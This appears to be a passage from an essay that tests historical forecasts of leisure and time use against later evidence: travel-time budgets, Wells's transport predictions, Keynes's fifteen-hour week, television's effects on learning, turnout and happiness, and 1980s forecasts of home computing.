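The same pattern appears over time in England, where people keep a seven-day travel diary for the Department for Transport (DfT). DfT's *NTS 2025* (2026) reports that the distance people travelled in a year rose between the early 1970s and the early 2000s, while the time they spent travelling stayed broadly the same. The average was 370 hours in 2019, or 61 minutes a day, and 342 hours in 2025. But by 2025 most households had switched to a digital diary that appears to miss some short trips, so much of the latest fall may not be real.

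### The case against a fixed travel time

Many transport researchers doubt that people spend a fixed hour a day travelling. Mokhtarian and Chen (2004), in *TTB or not TTB, that is the question*, reviewed more than two dozen studies of the "travel time budget" and found large differences between people. In one study, men with full-time jobs travelled for about three times as long as retired women. A comparison of twelve countries found averages from 39 to 90 minutes a day, which its researchers called a "remarkably narrow range". Londoners averaged 68 minutes, while people elsewhere in Britain averaged 56 to 60. Gallotti, Bazzani and Rambaldi (2015), in *Understanding the variability of daily travel-time expenditures using GPS trajectory data*, tracked vehicles in 24 Italian cities and found significant differences between cities and between drivers in the same city.

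Average travel time also changes. In the San Francisco Bay Area, weekday travel rose from 52 minutes a person in 1965 to 64 in 1981, then fell to 62 in 1990. Travel time rose in the region around Osaka between 1970 and 2000, and in three of the four largest French cities between the 1970s and the 1990s. Commutes can lengthen even when total travel time does not. The TUC, a British trade union federation, calculated that the average British worker's daily commute took nearly 59 minutes in 2018, more than five minutes longer than a decade earlier.

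Some of the disagreement comes from the surveys. Many early ones left out walking, which accounted for 30 to 40 percent of British travel time in the 1970s. When people in such a survey switch from walking to driving, their recorded travel time rises even if their total travel time does not. That may explain some or all of an apparent increase in Washington, DC, between 1968 and 1988. Zahavi counted only people who had made a motorised trip, because their average travel time was stable, unlike the average for everybody. Mokhtarian and Chen object that this selects the result that fits the theory. Ahmed and Stopher (2014), in *Seventy Minutes Plus or Minus 10*, concluded that studies differ too much in data and method to be compared properly.

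There is also evidence that people spend some of the travel time they save on other activities, at least at first. Mokhtarian and Chen cite a 1997 estimate that cutting a commute by 10 minutes gives a person about 7 more minutes of activity at home, 2 more of activity elsewhere and less than half a minute of extra travel. If people had a fixed travel-time budget, all 10 minutes would go to extra travel. Both findings could be true if the extra travel comes later, when people move house or change jobs, or when shops relocate to suit drivers.

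Travel time is regular only as an average for whole countries, and Hunter-Batal and colleagues also prefer to call it a central tendency rather than a constant. Their figures range from 0.8 hours a day in Morocco to 1.8 in South Korea. But faster transport has not lowered the average, as it would have if forecasts of saved time were right. Nobody has established why. Fatigue may set an upper limit and the wish to get out of the house a lower one, or people may fit travel into the time left after work and sleep.

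### Where the speed went

The car's main benefit was in where people could live. According to the US Census Bureau, 7 percent of Americans lived in suburbs in 1910 and 50 percent in 2000. Pooley, Turnbull and Adams point out that in nineteenth-century Britain most people lived within walking distance of work and moved house when a new job was too far away, but in the twentieth century they could stay in the same house and travel further.

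Wells therefore predicted settlement patterns well. In 2007 Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, judged about 80 percent of the dozens of predictions in *Anticipations* at least partly right and 60 percent "extremely accurate". Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* summarises the count, which covers the whole book, including war, religion and marriage, not just transport. "Partly right" is also a generous category, and Crabtree made the judgements alone, knowing the outcomes. Even an apparent miss can be hard to grade. Wells expected 40 million people in greater New York, and the metropolitan area had 19 million when Crabtree wrote, but Wells had in mind a region of about 31,000 square miles, much larger than the area behind the lower figure.

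The forecast about shops, schools and doctors was right for families with a car and less so for everyone else. Wells noted that English market towns stood 8 to 15 miles apart because a farmer had to get there and back by daylight. Cars and buses removed that limit, and services then moved to the larger towns. The United States had about 149,000 one-teacher schools in 1930 and fewer than 2,000 by the early 1970s, as children travelled further to bigger schools. *The Devil Wagon in God's Country* (1979), Michael Berger's history of the car in rural America, describes how farm families could reach hospitals and specialists in town, while many villages lost their own doctor. Services became more distant, but they often took less time to reach if someone in the household could drive.

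### Deaths, jams and dirt

Wells described London's horse traffic as dangerous and expected the new roads to be "safe and convenient". By 1939 road crashes were killing more than 30,000 Americans a year, and the annual toll reached almost 55,000 in 1972. Worldwide, crashes now kill about 1.2 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization. American deaths per mile in 2019 were about a tenth of the 1939 rate, but people drove so many more miles that the total stayed high. Futurama proposed automatic control to reduce the danger, which was obvious by then, but ordinary drivers in 1960 had no such system.

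Congestion was easier to foresee, and Wells did so in part. He wrote that widening streets would fail because "every new artery means a series of new whirlpools of traffic", but he did not apply this to his motor roads, which he thought could simply be built wider. *Human Mobility* (2017), a review of research on how people move around, reports that in American cities the delay due to congestion grows with population to the power of about 1.3. A city twice as large has about two and a half times the delay, which is one reason travel in big cities takes longer than a fixed hour would allow.

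*Scientific American* judged the car by the nuisances of horses, such as manure, and was right that the car would remove them. But in the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced much of Los Angeles's smog to car exhaust, and road traffic is now a major source of city noise.

### Commuting and life satisfaction

The 1899 forecast of less "nervousness, distraction, and strain" is about how people feel, and researchers have studied people's feelings more closely during commuting than during any other kind of travel. In 2004 Daniel Kahneman, Alan Krueger and colleagues asked 909 working women in Texas to go through the previous day episode by episode. The women's mood was worse while commuting than during almost any other activity, including housework.

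The evidence on commuting and life satisfaction is more mixed. Stutzer and Frey (2008), in *Stress That Doesn't Pay*, used a large German survey that interviewed the same people over many years. On a scale from 0 to 10, people who commuted for 10 minutes or less each way averaged 7.24, and those who commuted for more than 30 minutes averaged 7.00. In theory there should be no gap, because people would accept a long commute only in return for better pay or a better home. Clark and colleagues (2020), in *How commuting affects subjective wellbeing*, followed more than 26,000 employees in England and did not find that longer commutes lowered life satisfaction overall. Longer commutes were, however, linked to less satisfaction with jobs and leisure time, and to worse mental health. An extra 20 minutes of commuting a day reduced job satisfaction as much as a 19 percent pay cut.

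A long commute seems to worsen the day more reliably than it lowers people's rating of their lives, and even the German gap is only a quarter of a point. These studies compare long commutes with short ones, not life with and without cars. If the car left total travel time about the same, it probably did little to change the hours that people dislike. Any lasting gain in happiness would have to come from the homes, jobs and company that people could reach by travelling farther, and studies of commuting time do not measure that gain.

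## Forecasts of a shorter working week

Forecasters expected machines to shorten paid work as well as housework and journeys, and they were unusually willing to say by how much. The most famous, the British economist John Maynard Keynes, was about right on how much richer people would become, but working hours fell far less than he expected. Most of the free time British men have gained since his forecast comes after they retire.

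### Three hours a day, or two

Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, predicted that within a hundred years living standards in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times what they were then. If there were no major war or large rise in population, people would have met their basic needs and would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. According to The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?*, Keynes thought the economy would not need even that much work, but that people would want to do a little to feel content. His forecast was therefore mainly that most people would choose to nearly stop working once they could afford to.

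Others in the 1930s gave similar figures, and the economist Stuart Chase collected many of them in a 1934 book. The technocrats, a movement that wanted engineers to run the economy, promised every North American family $20,000 a year, about $400,000 in today's money, for a 16-hour week. The electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz predicted a two-hour day. A bill for a 30-hour week went before the US Congress but never became law. Most of these forecasts can't be judged right or wrong, because they had no date and some of them described what industry could do if it were better organised. The inventor Buckminster Fuller may have been right in calculating that four million Americans, each working 364 hours a year, could meet the whole country's survival needs, but few Americans wanted only the necessities.

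In the 1960s automation revived forecasts of a shorter working week, often as warnings. In 1964 the physicist Dennis Gabor named nuclear war, overpopulation and the "Age of Leisure" as three great dangers, and expected the last within a generation. In 1966 Time's *The Futurists* quoted John Fisher of the research group Tempo, who thought that by 1984 people would spend 25 years in education, 25 at work and 25 in retirement, and that taking a second job would become as shameful as bigamy.

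### Kahn and Wiener's figures for 2000

The most detailed numbers came from the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener in *The Year 2000* (1967), as quoted in Veal's *The Elusive Leisure Society* (2009). They started from an average of 2,000 hours a year for Americans who worked more or less full time, and extending the post-war trend gave 1,700 to 1,900 hours by 2000. But they thought workers would probably start taking more of their rising productivity as free time, in which case hours could fall well below 1,500, and possibly below 1,000. One of their scenarios had a 1,600-hour year, and another, for a "leisure-orientated" society, had 1,100 hours, with 147 working days and 218 days off.

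Kahn and Wiener gave little reason to expect this change, and had just noted that workers had taken very little of the post-war gains as leisure. In a separate article, they listed leisure among the long-term trends of Western society but described that trend as recent (Kahn and Wiener, 1967).

JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a Japanese research institute's table of OECD figures, lists American hours as 1,880 in 2000 and 1,796 in 2024. The table below compares the falls from 2,000 hours with those implied by Kahn and Wiener's figures.

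| Kahn and Wiener's figure for 2000 | Forecast fall | Realised share in 2000 | Realised share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 hours (trend, upper end) | 100 | 1.20 | 2.04 |
| 1,700 hours (trend, lower end) | 300 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 1,600 hours (scenario) | 400 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 1,500 hours ("substantially below" this) | 500 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 1,100 hours (leisure-orientated society) | 900 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

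The plain extrapolation came closest, and Kahn and Wiener's other forecasts were less accurate the further they departed from it. Even these shares are probably too high, because the OECD counts part-time workers, whereas Kahn and Wiener's 2,000 hours described people working more or less full time. The comparable figure for 2000 must therefore be higher than 1,880. In Britain, Michael Dower forecast in 1965 that the basic industrial week would fall to 30 hours by 2000. Full-time workers in rich countries still average between 35 and 42 hours a week, according to *Revisiting Keynes Predictions About Work and Leisure* (2024).

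### The doubters

Veal found that nearly everyone who wrote about a coming "leisure society" expected hours to keep falling, though many dreaded the result. A few writers doubted that hours would fall. The political scientist Sebastian de Grazia observed in 1962 that people had been predicting more free time since the industrial revolution and had always been wrong. In 1967 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called the new era of leisure "a conventional conversation piece". He pointed out that the average working week in American industry had barely changed in thirty years, while real weekly earnings had nearly doubled. He blamed advertising, which he said kept people wanting more goods.

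In 1970 the journalist Gilbert Burck argued in *Fortune* that the hours people saved in making goods would go into providing services, where productivity is harder to raise. He expected services to account for 17 million of the 20 million workers that the American labour force would gain between 1968 and 1980. The actual figure was 21 million of 22 million. The Swedish economist Staffan Linder argued in the same year that richer people feel more rushed because they have more things to use and maintain in the same 24 hours.

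Burck's forecast has held up best. Galbraith erred in the other direction, concluding that men would work longer hours as their incomes rose, but average hours have drifted down. Fortune's *The leisure revolution that never came* (2014), which looks back at Burck's article, reports that average annual hours in America fell from about 1,800 in 1972 to 1,700 in 2011, and that they fell twice as fast between 1953 and 1972. Its figures and the OECD's come from different series, but both show a slow decline.

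The most accurate forecast, and the most modest, came from a committee of the British House of Lords, which expected in 1973 that shorter working weeks would free one or two hours a week over the following decade. *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021) puts British men's hours at 2,157 a year in 1971 and 2,062 in 1981, a fall of 1.8 hours a week.

### Testing Keynes on a working week

Crafts used the same series to test Keynes's forecast. A person who sleeps eight hours a night has 112 waking hours a week, and subtracting paid work leaves the time for leisure and home production combined. Crafts used men's hours, because Keynes was clearly writing about men, and averaged annual hours over 52 weeks so that holidays count as time off.

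| | 1931 | 2011 | Keynes's forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid hours a year | 2,500 | 1,840 | 780 |
| Paid hours a week | 48.1 | 35.4 | 15 |
| Other waking hours a week | 63.9 | 76.6 | 97 |
| Rise in other waking hours since 1931 | | 19.9% | 51.8% |

The actual rise was 19.9 percent and the forecast rise was 51.8 percent, so the realised share is 0.38. An earlier version of the paper used hours for men and women together. It gave a forecast rise of 48.1 percent and an actual rise of 22.7 percent, a share of 0.47. Keynes overstated the change on either set of figures.

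His forecast was for 2030. If hours had fallen at a steady pace, about four-fifths of the predicted fall would have happened by 2011, but the actual fall was a little under half of that. The forecast is unlikely to be met, because British men would have to work 1,060 fewer hours a year in 2030 than they did in 2011, and the OECD's figures for all British workers rose slightly, from 1,492 hours in 2010 to 1,512 in 2024.

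### Testing Keynes on a lifetime

The length of the working week doesn't account for retirement, which has grown much longer since 1930. Crafts therefore calculated how many hours a man of 20 could expect to spend at work and away from it over the rest of his life. He took life expectancy at 20 and estimated the length of retirement from the chances of surviving to each age and of retiring at it. He multiplied the expected years before retirement by annual paid hours to get the time at work. He then subtracted this from the man's expected waking hours, at 5,844 a year, to get the time away from work.

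Keynes never made a forecast for a whole life, so Crafts had to infer one. He assumed a 780-hour working year, retirement at 65, and the life expectancy of 1961. He chose 1961 because leading population forecasters in the 1930s expected death rates to fall until about then and stop. The years in the last column below follow from Crafts's totals.

| For a man aged 20 | 1931 | 2011 | 2011, as Keynes might have forecast it |
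|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life left | 47.1 | 59.4 | 50.3 |
| Years before retirement | 42.4 | 43.0 | 45.2 |
| Years in retirement | 4.7 | 16.4 | 5.1 |
| Lifetime hours of paid work | 106,100 | 79,175 | 35,233 |
| Lifetime hours of leisure and home production | 169,152 | 267,959 | 258,720 |
| Rise since 1931 | | 58.4% | 53.0% |

On this measure Keynes understated the change, which was 1.10 times what he forecast. In the earlier version by Crafts, the actual rise was 60.1 percent and the forecast rise was 50.7 to 53.1 percent, depending on whether everyone retired at 65 or 60, which gives a ratio of 1.13 to 1.19. Averaged over his adult life, including retirement, a man's paid work fell from about 43 hours a week to 26. Fisher's forecast of 25 years of retirement was still far too high, as a British man aged 20 in 1981 could expect about ten.

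Longer life explains most of the result. The number of years before retirement hardly changed between 1931 and 2011, and retirement accounts for 69 percent of the extra hours. By a simple calculation from Crafts's figures, if Keynes had known how long men would live and when they would retire, his 15-hour week would have implied a rise of about 85 percent, and the realised share would be 0.68. The figure of 1.10 therefore combines Keynes's overstated forecast about work with a forecast about death rates that Crafts had to supply. It is a fair measure of how much free time men gained, but it doesn't make Keynes right about working hours.

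Men also spent some of the extra time on housework. Men with working wives do more at home, and the share of married British women with jobs rose from about 10 percent in 1931 to 49 percent in 1971. Crafts estimates that lifetime leisure alone rose by 42.4 percent, three-quarters of the 56.5 percent in his version of Keynes's forecast. No British time diaries exist for men in 1931, so he guessed that they did half as much housework as men in the 1970s. With other guesses, the estimated rise in leisure ranges from 37 to 48 percent.

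Whether Keynes's forecast has been met depends on how leisure in retirement is valued. Robert and Edward Skidelsky object that it must be wrong to crowd so much leisure into the last years of life, when people may be less able to enjoy it. In his earlier version, Crafts tried counting each hour in retirement as half an hour. Applying the same method to his revised figures gives a 41.5 percent rise in free time, against 56.7 percent in the Keynes column, and lowers the realised share from 1.10 to 0.73.

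Crafts replies that older people seem to enjoy their lives. In British surveys from 2011 to 2015, average life satisfaction was 7.8 out of 10 at 65 and 7.7 at 85, higher than at any age between 20 and 65. Since the people with the most leisure are among the most satisfied, this counts against Keynes's fear that a life without much work would bring on "a general 'nervous breakdown'". The surveys don't show that a retired person's free hour is worth as much as a young parent's.

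### Leisure in the United States

American leisure has also grown mostly among the young and the old. Ramey (2010), in *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America*, summarises estimates she made with Neville Francis for the years since 1900. They defined leisure as the time left after paid work, home production, school, commuting and personal care. Output per hour rose eightfold over the century, yet people aged 25 to 54 had about as much leisure in 2005 as in 1900. People over 65 gained fourteen hours a week, and those aged 14 to 25 gained about five.

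The familiar fall in the working week from 60 hours to 40 happened in factories, which employed only a fifth of American workers in 1900. Farms and government together employed twice as many and had shorter average weeks, partly because farm work is seasonal. Paid work by men aged 25 to 54 fell from 50 hours a week in 1900 to 37 in 2005, but women of the same age added 18 hours, so the average for both sexes changed by only a few hours. People born in 1950 had almost 50 percent more leisure over their lifetimes than people born in 1890, mainly because they lived longer. The share of their lives spent on leisure rose only from 24 to 25 percent.

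The economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst were more optimistic, finding that between 1965 and 2003 leisure rose by roughly six to nine hours a week for men of working age and four to eight for women. Part of the difference from Ramey and Francis's result comes from the starting date, because 1965 falls just before the steepest drop in women's housework. Most of the rest comes from definitions. Aguiar and Hurst used several measures of leisure, the broader of which include sleep, meals and time with children. Ramey and Francis put personal care in a separate category and treated childcare as work, and parents have spent much more time on childcare since the 1990s.

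### Why people took the money

Keynes was right about growth. By 2011 British income per person was a little over five times its 1931 level, and the United States was on course for eight times its 1929 level, according to Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*. But people earned part of that income by working more than the 15 hours a week he forecast. Crafts's figures imply that British output per hour rose about sevenfold between 1931 and 2011. With that productivity and a 15-hour week, income would have been only about 2.2 times its 1931 level, roughly what Britons had in the mid-1960s. This estimate is rough because it ignores changes in how many people had jobs, but it implies that Keynes expected people to give up more than half of the income they had by 2011.

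Economists describe this choice in terms of two opposing effects of higher pay. The income effect makes people work less, because they can afford more time off. The substitution effect makes them work more, because each hour off now costs more in lost earnings. Suppose a worker has T waking hours, works h of them for a wage w, and chooses h to maximise

log(w × h) + b × log(T − h)

where b is the weight the worker puts on leisure. The best choice is h = T ÷ (1 + b). The wage has dropped out, so a worker who chose 48 hours would still choose 48 after an eightfold rise in pay. Keynes had something closer to a fixed target in mind. A worker who wanted only the old standard of living would need just 6 hours after the same rise. Ramey concludes that the two effects must have come close to cancelling out in twentieth-century America.

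A fixed target was implausible partly because there were new things to buy. The inventions that raised output at work came with cars and washing machines for the home, and people began to buy equipment and flights for their leisure. Keynes also recognised that some wants concern status and may be insatiable because everyone else is getting richer too, but he expected these wants to matter less than they did. Work also became more pleasant. The economist Robert Gordon classed 47 percent of American jobs in 1910 as disagreeable, mostly farm work, manual labour and domestic service, compared with 3 percent in 2009.

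Friedman doubts that more pleasant work is the main reason the American working week stopped shrinking, because people had been leaving farms and dirty factories long before then. The week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, much as Keynes would have expected, and then stopped falling. The distribution of economic gains did change in the 1970s. The median American family's income grew by 2.8 percent a year after inflation between 1947 and 1973, and by 0.3 percent a year from then until 2012. Average hourly pay for non-supervisory workers was lower in 2013 than in 1973. Families in the middle therefore had little extra income to exchange for time off.

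Unequal gains explain the stall in working hours better for ordinary workers than for the well paid, who got richer but did not cut their hours. According to Crafts, highly educated British men did 320 minutes of paid work a day in 1974 and 332 in 2014, while the figure for less educated men fell from 356 to 318. Fortune reports that highly educated American men lost 1.2 hours of leisure a week between 1985 and 2007. One would expect this if the substitution effect is strong at high wages, or if professional work has become more enjoyable or more competitive.

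Kahn and Wiener also expected too much growth. Veal infers that they assumed productivity gains of 3 percent a year, which would have raised output per hour by 150 percent by 2000. Growth slowed in the 1970s, and the actual rise was about 85 percent. Even so, an American in 2000 could still have earned the income of the late 1960s by working about 1,080 hours a year, close to their leisure scenario, if workers had received the whole gain.

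Crafts adds that longer retirements give people a reason to work long hours beforehand. A British man who reached 65 could expect to live 11.4 more years in 1931 and 18.3 in 2011, so by 2011 he needed about 1.6 times as much saved to live equally well. In some pension schemes, a man who went half-time at 55 would lose part of his pension for life as well as half his pay.

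## Television and free time

Between 1965 and 1995, Americans gained about six hours of leisure a week and watched about six more hours of television. Free time among adults aged 19 to 64 rose from 34.8 to 41 hours a week, according to the diary figures in *Does Watching TV Make Us Happy?* by Frey, Benesch and Stutzer (2006). Television changed how people spent their time more than appliances or cars did, yet one well-known early forecast said families would have no time for it. Warnings that it would damage children's learning and make people unhappy now look exaggerated, but warnings about its effect on community life were at least partly right.

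### What forecasters expected

Regular television broadcasting began in the United States in April 1939, when the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) showed President Roosevelt speaking at the New York World's Fair. According to Mental Floss, a *New York Times* reporter objected that viewers had to sit and stare at a screen, and that "the average American family hasn't time for it". Early sales fitted that view, as shops around New York sold fewer than 400 sets in five months. In October, Harry Boyd Brown of Philco, a radio manufacturer, said that a forecast of more than 10,000 sets in American homes by 1941 could easily be an exaggeration.

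Brown was right to be cautious about the next two years. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) reports that the government banned new stations during the Second World War, when Americans had fewer than 20,000 sets, and froze new licences from 1948 to 1952. But once a station opened, ownership often rose from zero to 70 percent of households in about five years. By 1960, 87 percent of American households had a set. In Japan, too, television spread much faster than broadcasters had expected.

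The *Times* reporter's remark comes from a list of inaccurate predictions, so it is a poor guide to what most people thought. In the same year, *When Television Comes* in the New York Daily News predicted that "visual broadcasting" would greatly influence people's daily lives and amusements. Neither writer estimated how many hours people would spend watching.

The industry's forecasts were optimistic. In 1931 RCA's president, David Sarnoff, asked in *The Coming of Television* what television would do to radio and the cinema. After the war, a speaker in RCA's magazine, *Radio Age*, answered that it would be "folly" to expect television to replace cinemas, and that television could multiply their audiences, as broadcasting had for concert halls. Promoters also saw it as a way to teach, and New York had used it to train thousands of air-raid wardens during the war. Advertisers pictured families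 gathered around the set. In the early 1960s two CBS executives predicted a great gain for democracy. Sig Mickelson expected an "infinite broadening of the democratic process", and Frank Stanton expected a new link between Washington and the people.

Critics and educators were gloomier, and feared that television would harm children and conversation, much as later critics feared social media would. Steiner (1963) notes in *The People Look at Television* that for about fifteen years the public had watched television and liked it, while critics had watched the public and disliked what they saw. *Television, health, and happiness*, by Chadi and Hoffmann, opens with a more recent warning from the German politician Ursula von der Leyen that television "makes you fat, stupid, sad, and violent".

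### Ten hours a week

The best early evidence on viewing comes from a 1965 diary study that the Hungarian professor Alexander Szalai organised in 12 countries on both sides of the Iron Curtain. The share of people with a television ranged from 28 percent in Bulgaria to 95 percent in the United States, so the sociologist John Robinson could compare the days of people with and without one. Owners watched for nearly 90 minutes a day, or about a tenth of their waking time.

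| Activity | Owners compared with non-owners, hours a week |
|---|---|
| Watching television | about 10 more |
| Radio, cinema, books and magazines | 2.5 fewer |
| Social life outside the home, with the travel it involved | 2.5 fewer |
| Sleep, grooming, gardening, laundry and similar activities | nearly 4 fewer |

Sarnoff was right to ask about radio and film. Television owners listened to the radio about 60 percent less and read books and magazines 30 percent less. *Radio Age* had forecast that television could multiply cinema audiences, but owners spent 53 percent less time at the cinema. Cutting back on radio, cinema and reading freed only a quarter of the time they spent watching television. More of it came from sleeping less, doing fewer chores and going out less to see friends, which nobody at RCA seems to have foreseen. The hope that television would bring families together was a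 little more accurate, since owners had somewhat more company at home, though not enough to make up for the visits they no longer made.

People who bought a set may already have been different from those who didn't, which weakens these comparisons. Someone who disliked going out had more reason to want a television, and the few Americans without one in 1965 were hardly typical. But the pattern appeared in all 12 countries and remained after Robinson allowed for age and education. Other machines showed no similar pattern. Eastern Europeans had far fewer cars and appliances than people in the West, but spent about as long on travel and housework.

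A forecast that families had no time for television amounts to zero hours of viewing, so its realised share can't be calculated. If the *Times* reporter's forecast is generously treated as one hour a week, the share is about 10 in 1965 and about 16 in 2005, when Americans were watching for 16 hours a week. By comparison, routine housework for American town housewives fell by about eight hours a week between the 1920s and 1965. The 1965 viewing figure is probably too low for the whole population, because the American part of the study covered only people aged 18 to 64, according to the National Academies, and retired people watch more than average.

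Later researchers underestimated television too. In 1965, owners watched for about the same time whether their programmes were capitalist or socialist, and whether stations broadcast all day or only in the evening, so viewing seemed to have reached its limit. Within ten years, Americans were watching almost 15 hours a week, five hours more than before, perhaps because of colour. That increase was as large as the growth in their free time over the decade. Viewing in most other rich countries settled at 8 to 14 hours a week.

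Some published figures for television viewing are much higher. Gentzkow reports that American households with a set watched for five and a half hours a day in 1960, but that is the household's total, not each person's. Electronic meters also count time when the television is on while someone cooks. In West Germany in 1987, sets were on for about four hours a day, while people said they watched for 131 minutes. The 16 hours a week in American diaries excludes about five hours that people spent watching while doing something else.

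### Children's test scores

The warnings about children are easier to test, because the licensing freeze created a natural experiment. Slate explains the method using Seattle, which got television in 1948, and Denver, which got it in 1952. A Denver pupil aged 17 in 1965 was about four when television arrived, while a 12-year-old there had never lived without it. In Seattle, pupils of both ages had grown up with it. If early viewing harmed learning, the younger pupils should have scored worse relative to the older ones in Denver but not in Seattle.

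Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007), in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, applied this reasoning to the 1965 scores of almost 300,000 pupils across the country. Their best estimate is that each extra year of television before school raised adolescent scores by about 0.02 standard deviations. If the yearly effects add up, four years would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. They could also rule out harm greater than about 0.03 standard deviations a year, or a fall to roughly the 45th percentile over four years.

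Forecasts therefore overstated both how much television would teach children and how much it would harm their learning, at least for American children in the 1950s, who had few channels and few programs made for them. A later study may support the warning about learning, since Chadi and Hoffmann cite work by Hernæs and colleagues (2019) in which television reduced cognitive ability. The effect probably depends on what children watch and what they would otherwise be doing. Test scores also can't show whether television makes children violent.

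### Voters and neighbours

Gentzkow used the same uneven arrival of stations to test the forecasts about democracy. He followed turnout in about 3,000 American counties and compared places with similar populations that got television at different times. Television reduced turnout in midterm elections by about 2 percent per decade, enough to explain half of the decline since the 1950s. The estimated effect on presidential elections would account for about a quarter of the decline in their turnout, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

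The probable reason is that people swapped newspapers and radio, which covered local politics, for a medium that mostly did not. Newspaper circulation fell sharply when television arrived. In 1952, people in counties with television were less likely to be able to name the candidates, especially those for Congress. The 1965 diaries showed no difference in newspaper reading between television owners and non-owners. Gentzkow's comparison over time is better evidence for the United States, though, and American diaries recorded a steep fall in newspaper reading in later decades. CBS executives had some reason for hope, because radio had raised turnout in elections for governor in the 1930s. Gentzkow suggests this was because people could listen to the radio while reading a newspaper.

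In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam argued more broadly that television had played a major part in Americans' retreat from clubs and other organised groups. His causal evidence came from a single study, by Tannis MacBeth Williams (1986), which followed a Canadian town before and after it received television in the 1970s and compared it with two other isolated communities. Because the study covered only three communities, any other change in the town could be mistaken for an effect of television.

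*Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken 2009) used a much larger sample of about 600 villages in Java. Mountains block the signal to some villages but not to others nearby, so the number of channels a village receives depends partly on luck. Villagers watched about two hours of television a day, and each extra channel added seven minutes of television and seven of radio. The effects below are for one extra channel.

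| Measure | Average | Change with one more channel |
|---|---|---|
| Social groups in the village | 179 | about 7% fewer |
| Types of group an adult took part in over three months | 4.3 | 0.19 fewer |
| Adults who say most people can be trusted | 25% | about 4 percentage points fewer |

People did not make up for this by visiting each other more, and may have visited less. National data from before and after private channels began in 1993 also showed that people took part less, but trust in close neighbours hardly changed. Putnam had argued that weak community ties lead to worse government. Olken tested this by having engineers dig samples from newly built village roads to estimate how much money had gone missing. Villages with more channels had fewer people at the planning meetings but no more theft, and possibly less. The study can't separate the effects of television from those of radio,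 because places that received one well usually received the other well too.

American diaries support Putnam less clearly. Times Higher Education, reviewing a book of diary research, reports that time spent on activities that build community ties rose by just over an hour between 1965 and 1985, because sport and exercise rose by more than socialising fell. This counts against Putnam only if sport and exercise can replace time at clubs. The 12-country diaries and the evidence from Java both support the direction of the warning about visits and conversation, but Olken's village findings suggest that fewer meetings need not mean worse local government.

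### Viewing and life satisfaction

Frey and colleagues analysed a survey of about 42,000 people in 22 European countries in 2002–03. People who watched television for more than two and a half hours on a weekday rated their lives 0.18 points lower, out of 10, than similar people who watched for less than half an hour. Among workers who controlled their own hours, and so could do more with the time, those who watched for at least half an hour scored 0.33 to 0.38 points lower than those who watched less. Frey and colleagues suggested that people with weak self-control watch too much because the pleasure is immediate, while harms such as lost sleep and neglected friends come later. They acknowledged that unhappy people might simply watch more, and that only an outside change in access to television could show whether watching makes people less happy.

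In the late 1980s, West Germany had only recently allowed commercial television, and few households had cable. A handful of public transmitters happened to have a powerful frequency free. From 1988, people within reach of one at Wesel, in the west, could watch the commercial channel RTLplus with an ordinary aerial, and people further away could not. Chadi and Hoffmann compared the two groups using a survey that interviewed the same people every year. Those who gained the channel reported watching about 1.6 hours more television a week, on top of about 20, and doing less housework by about the same amount. Their life satisfaction rose by 0.29 points relative to everyone else's. Neither their satisfaction with their health nor their number of doctor visits changed.

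In the same survey, people who watched more were less satisfied with their lives, as in the European data. That link nearly disappeared when Chadi and Hoffmann followed individuals over time, so less happy people seem to choose to watch more. Chadi and Hoffmann found gains among heavy viewers too. This conflicts directly with *TV Channels, Self-Control and Happiness*, in which Benesch, Frey and Stutzer found that heavy viewers with access to more channels were less satisfied. Chadi and Hoffmann's design is better at separating cause from selection.

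The size of the German gain is hard to believe, however. It equals 0.18 points for each extra weekly hour, so watching one or two more hours a week would make up for a third or more of the satisfaction that people lose with their jobs. Chadi and Hoffmann suspect that people understated their extra viewing because television had a poor reputation. If so, the gain was spread over more hours, and each hour added less. The strongest result also depends on one region with about a tenth of the sample, and anything else that improved life there around 1989 would look like an effect of television.

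Findings on mood are similar to those of the German study, but less dramatic. When Americans in 1985 rated what they had just done, television scored 7.8 out of 10, against an average of 7 for all activities. When researchers asked about television in general, it scored 5.9 in 1975 and 4.8 in 1995, well below most other leisure. People may have been repeating television's bad reputation, or they may have enjoyed each evening's viewing but regretted the total. Neither kind of evidence gives much support to the warning that television makes people sad, though nobody in the German study went from having no television to having one.

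## Home computers, the internet and social life

Forecasters of the 1980s and 1990s expected home computers to change where people worked and shopped and how they made friends. They often named the right activities, but people took them up later and less completely than forecast. The best-known warning of the 1990s was that the internet was making its users lonely, but when the same researchers went back to the same families, they found that the effect had mostly disappeared.

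### The electronic cottage

In June 1982 the Institute for the Future, a Californian research organisation, released a study of how electronic information services might change American life by 1998. It covered teletext, which sent pages of text one way to a television set, and videotex, which also let the user send requests back. *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned* (Walton, 1982) reports that more than 98 percent of homes had a television or a telephone, so nearly all could in principle have received such a service. The researchers' main estimate was that 40 percent of households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century, according to a New York Times story reprinted in *HUMAN-NETS Digest V5 #73* (Pleasant, 1982). They expected videotex to affect society as profoundly as the car or commercial television had.

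Neither technology caught on as the researchers expected, which Pew Research Center attributes to slow speeds and a lack of common standards. Taken literally, the adoption forecast was almost entirely wrong. But the researchers also predicted that people would use their terminals to send messages, look things up, shop and bank. By 1998, about a quarter of Americans were online, on a network the study had not anticipated.

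Pew's review quotes predictions that programmers, data analysts and forecasters would work at home and choose their own hours. Households would get news bulletins only on topics they liked, along with music and video on demand. The system that brought information into the home would also send out information about "the preferences and behavior of its occupants". Most of this came true well after 1998. Netflix, for example, began streaming video in 2007.

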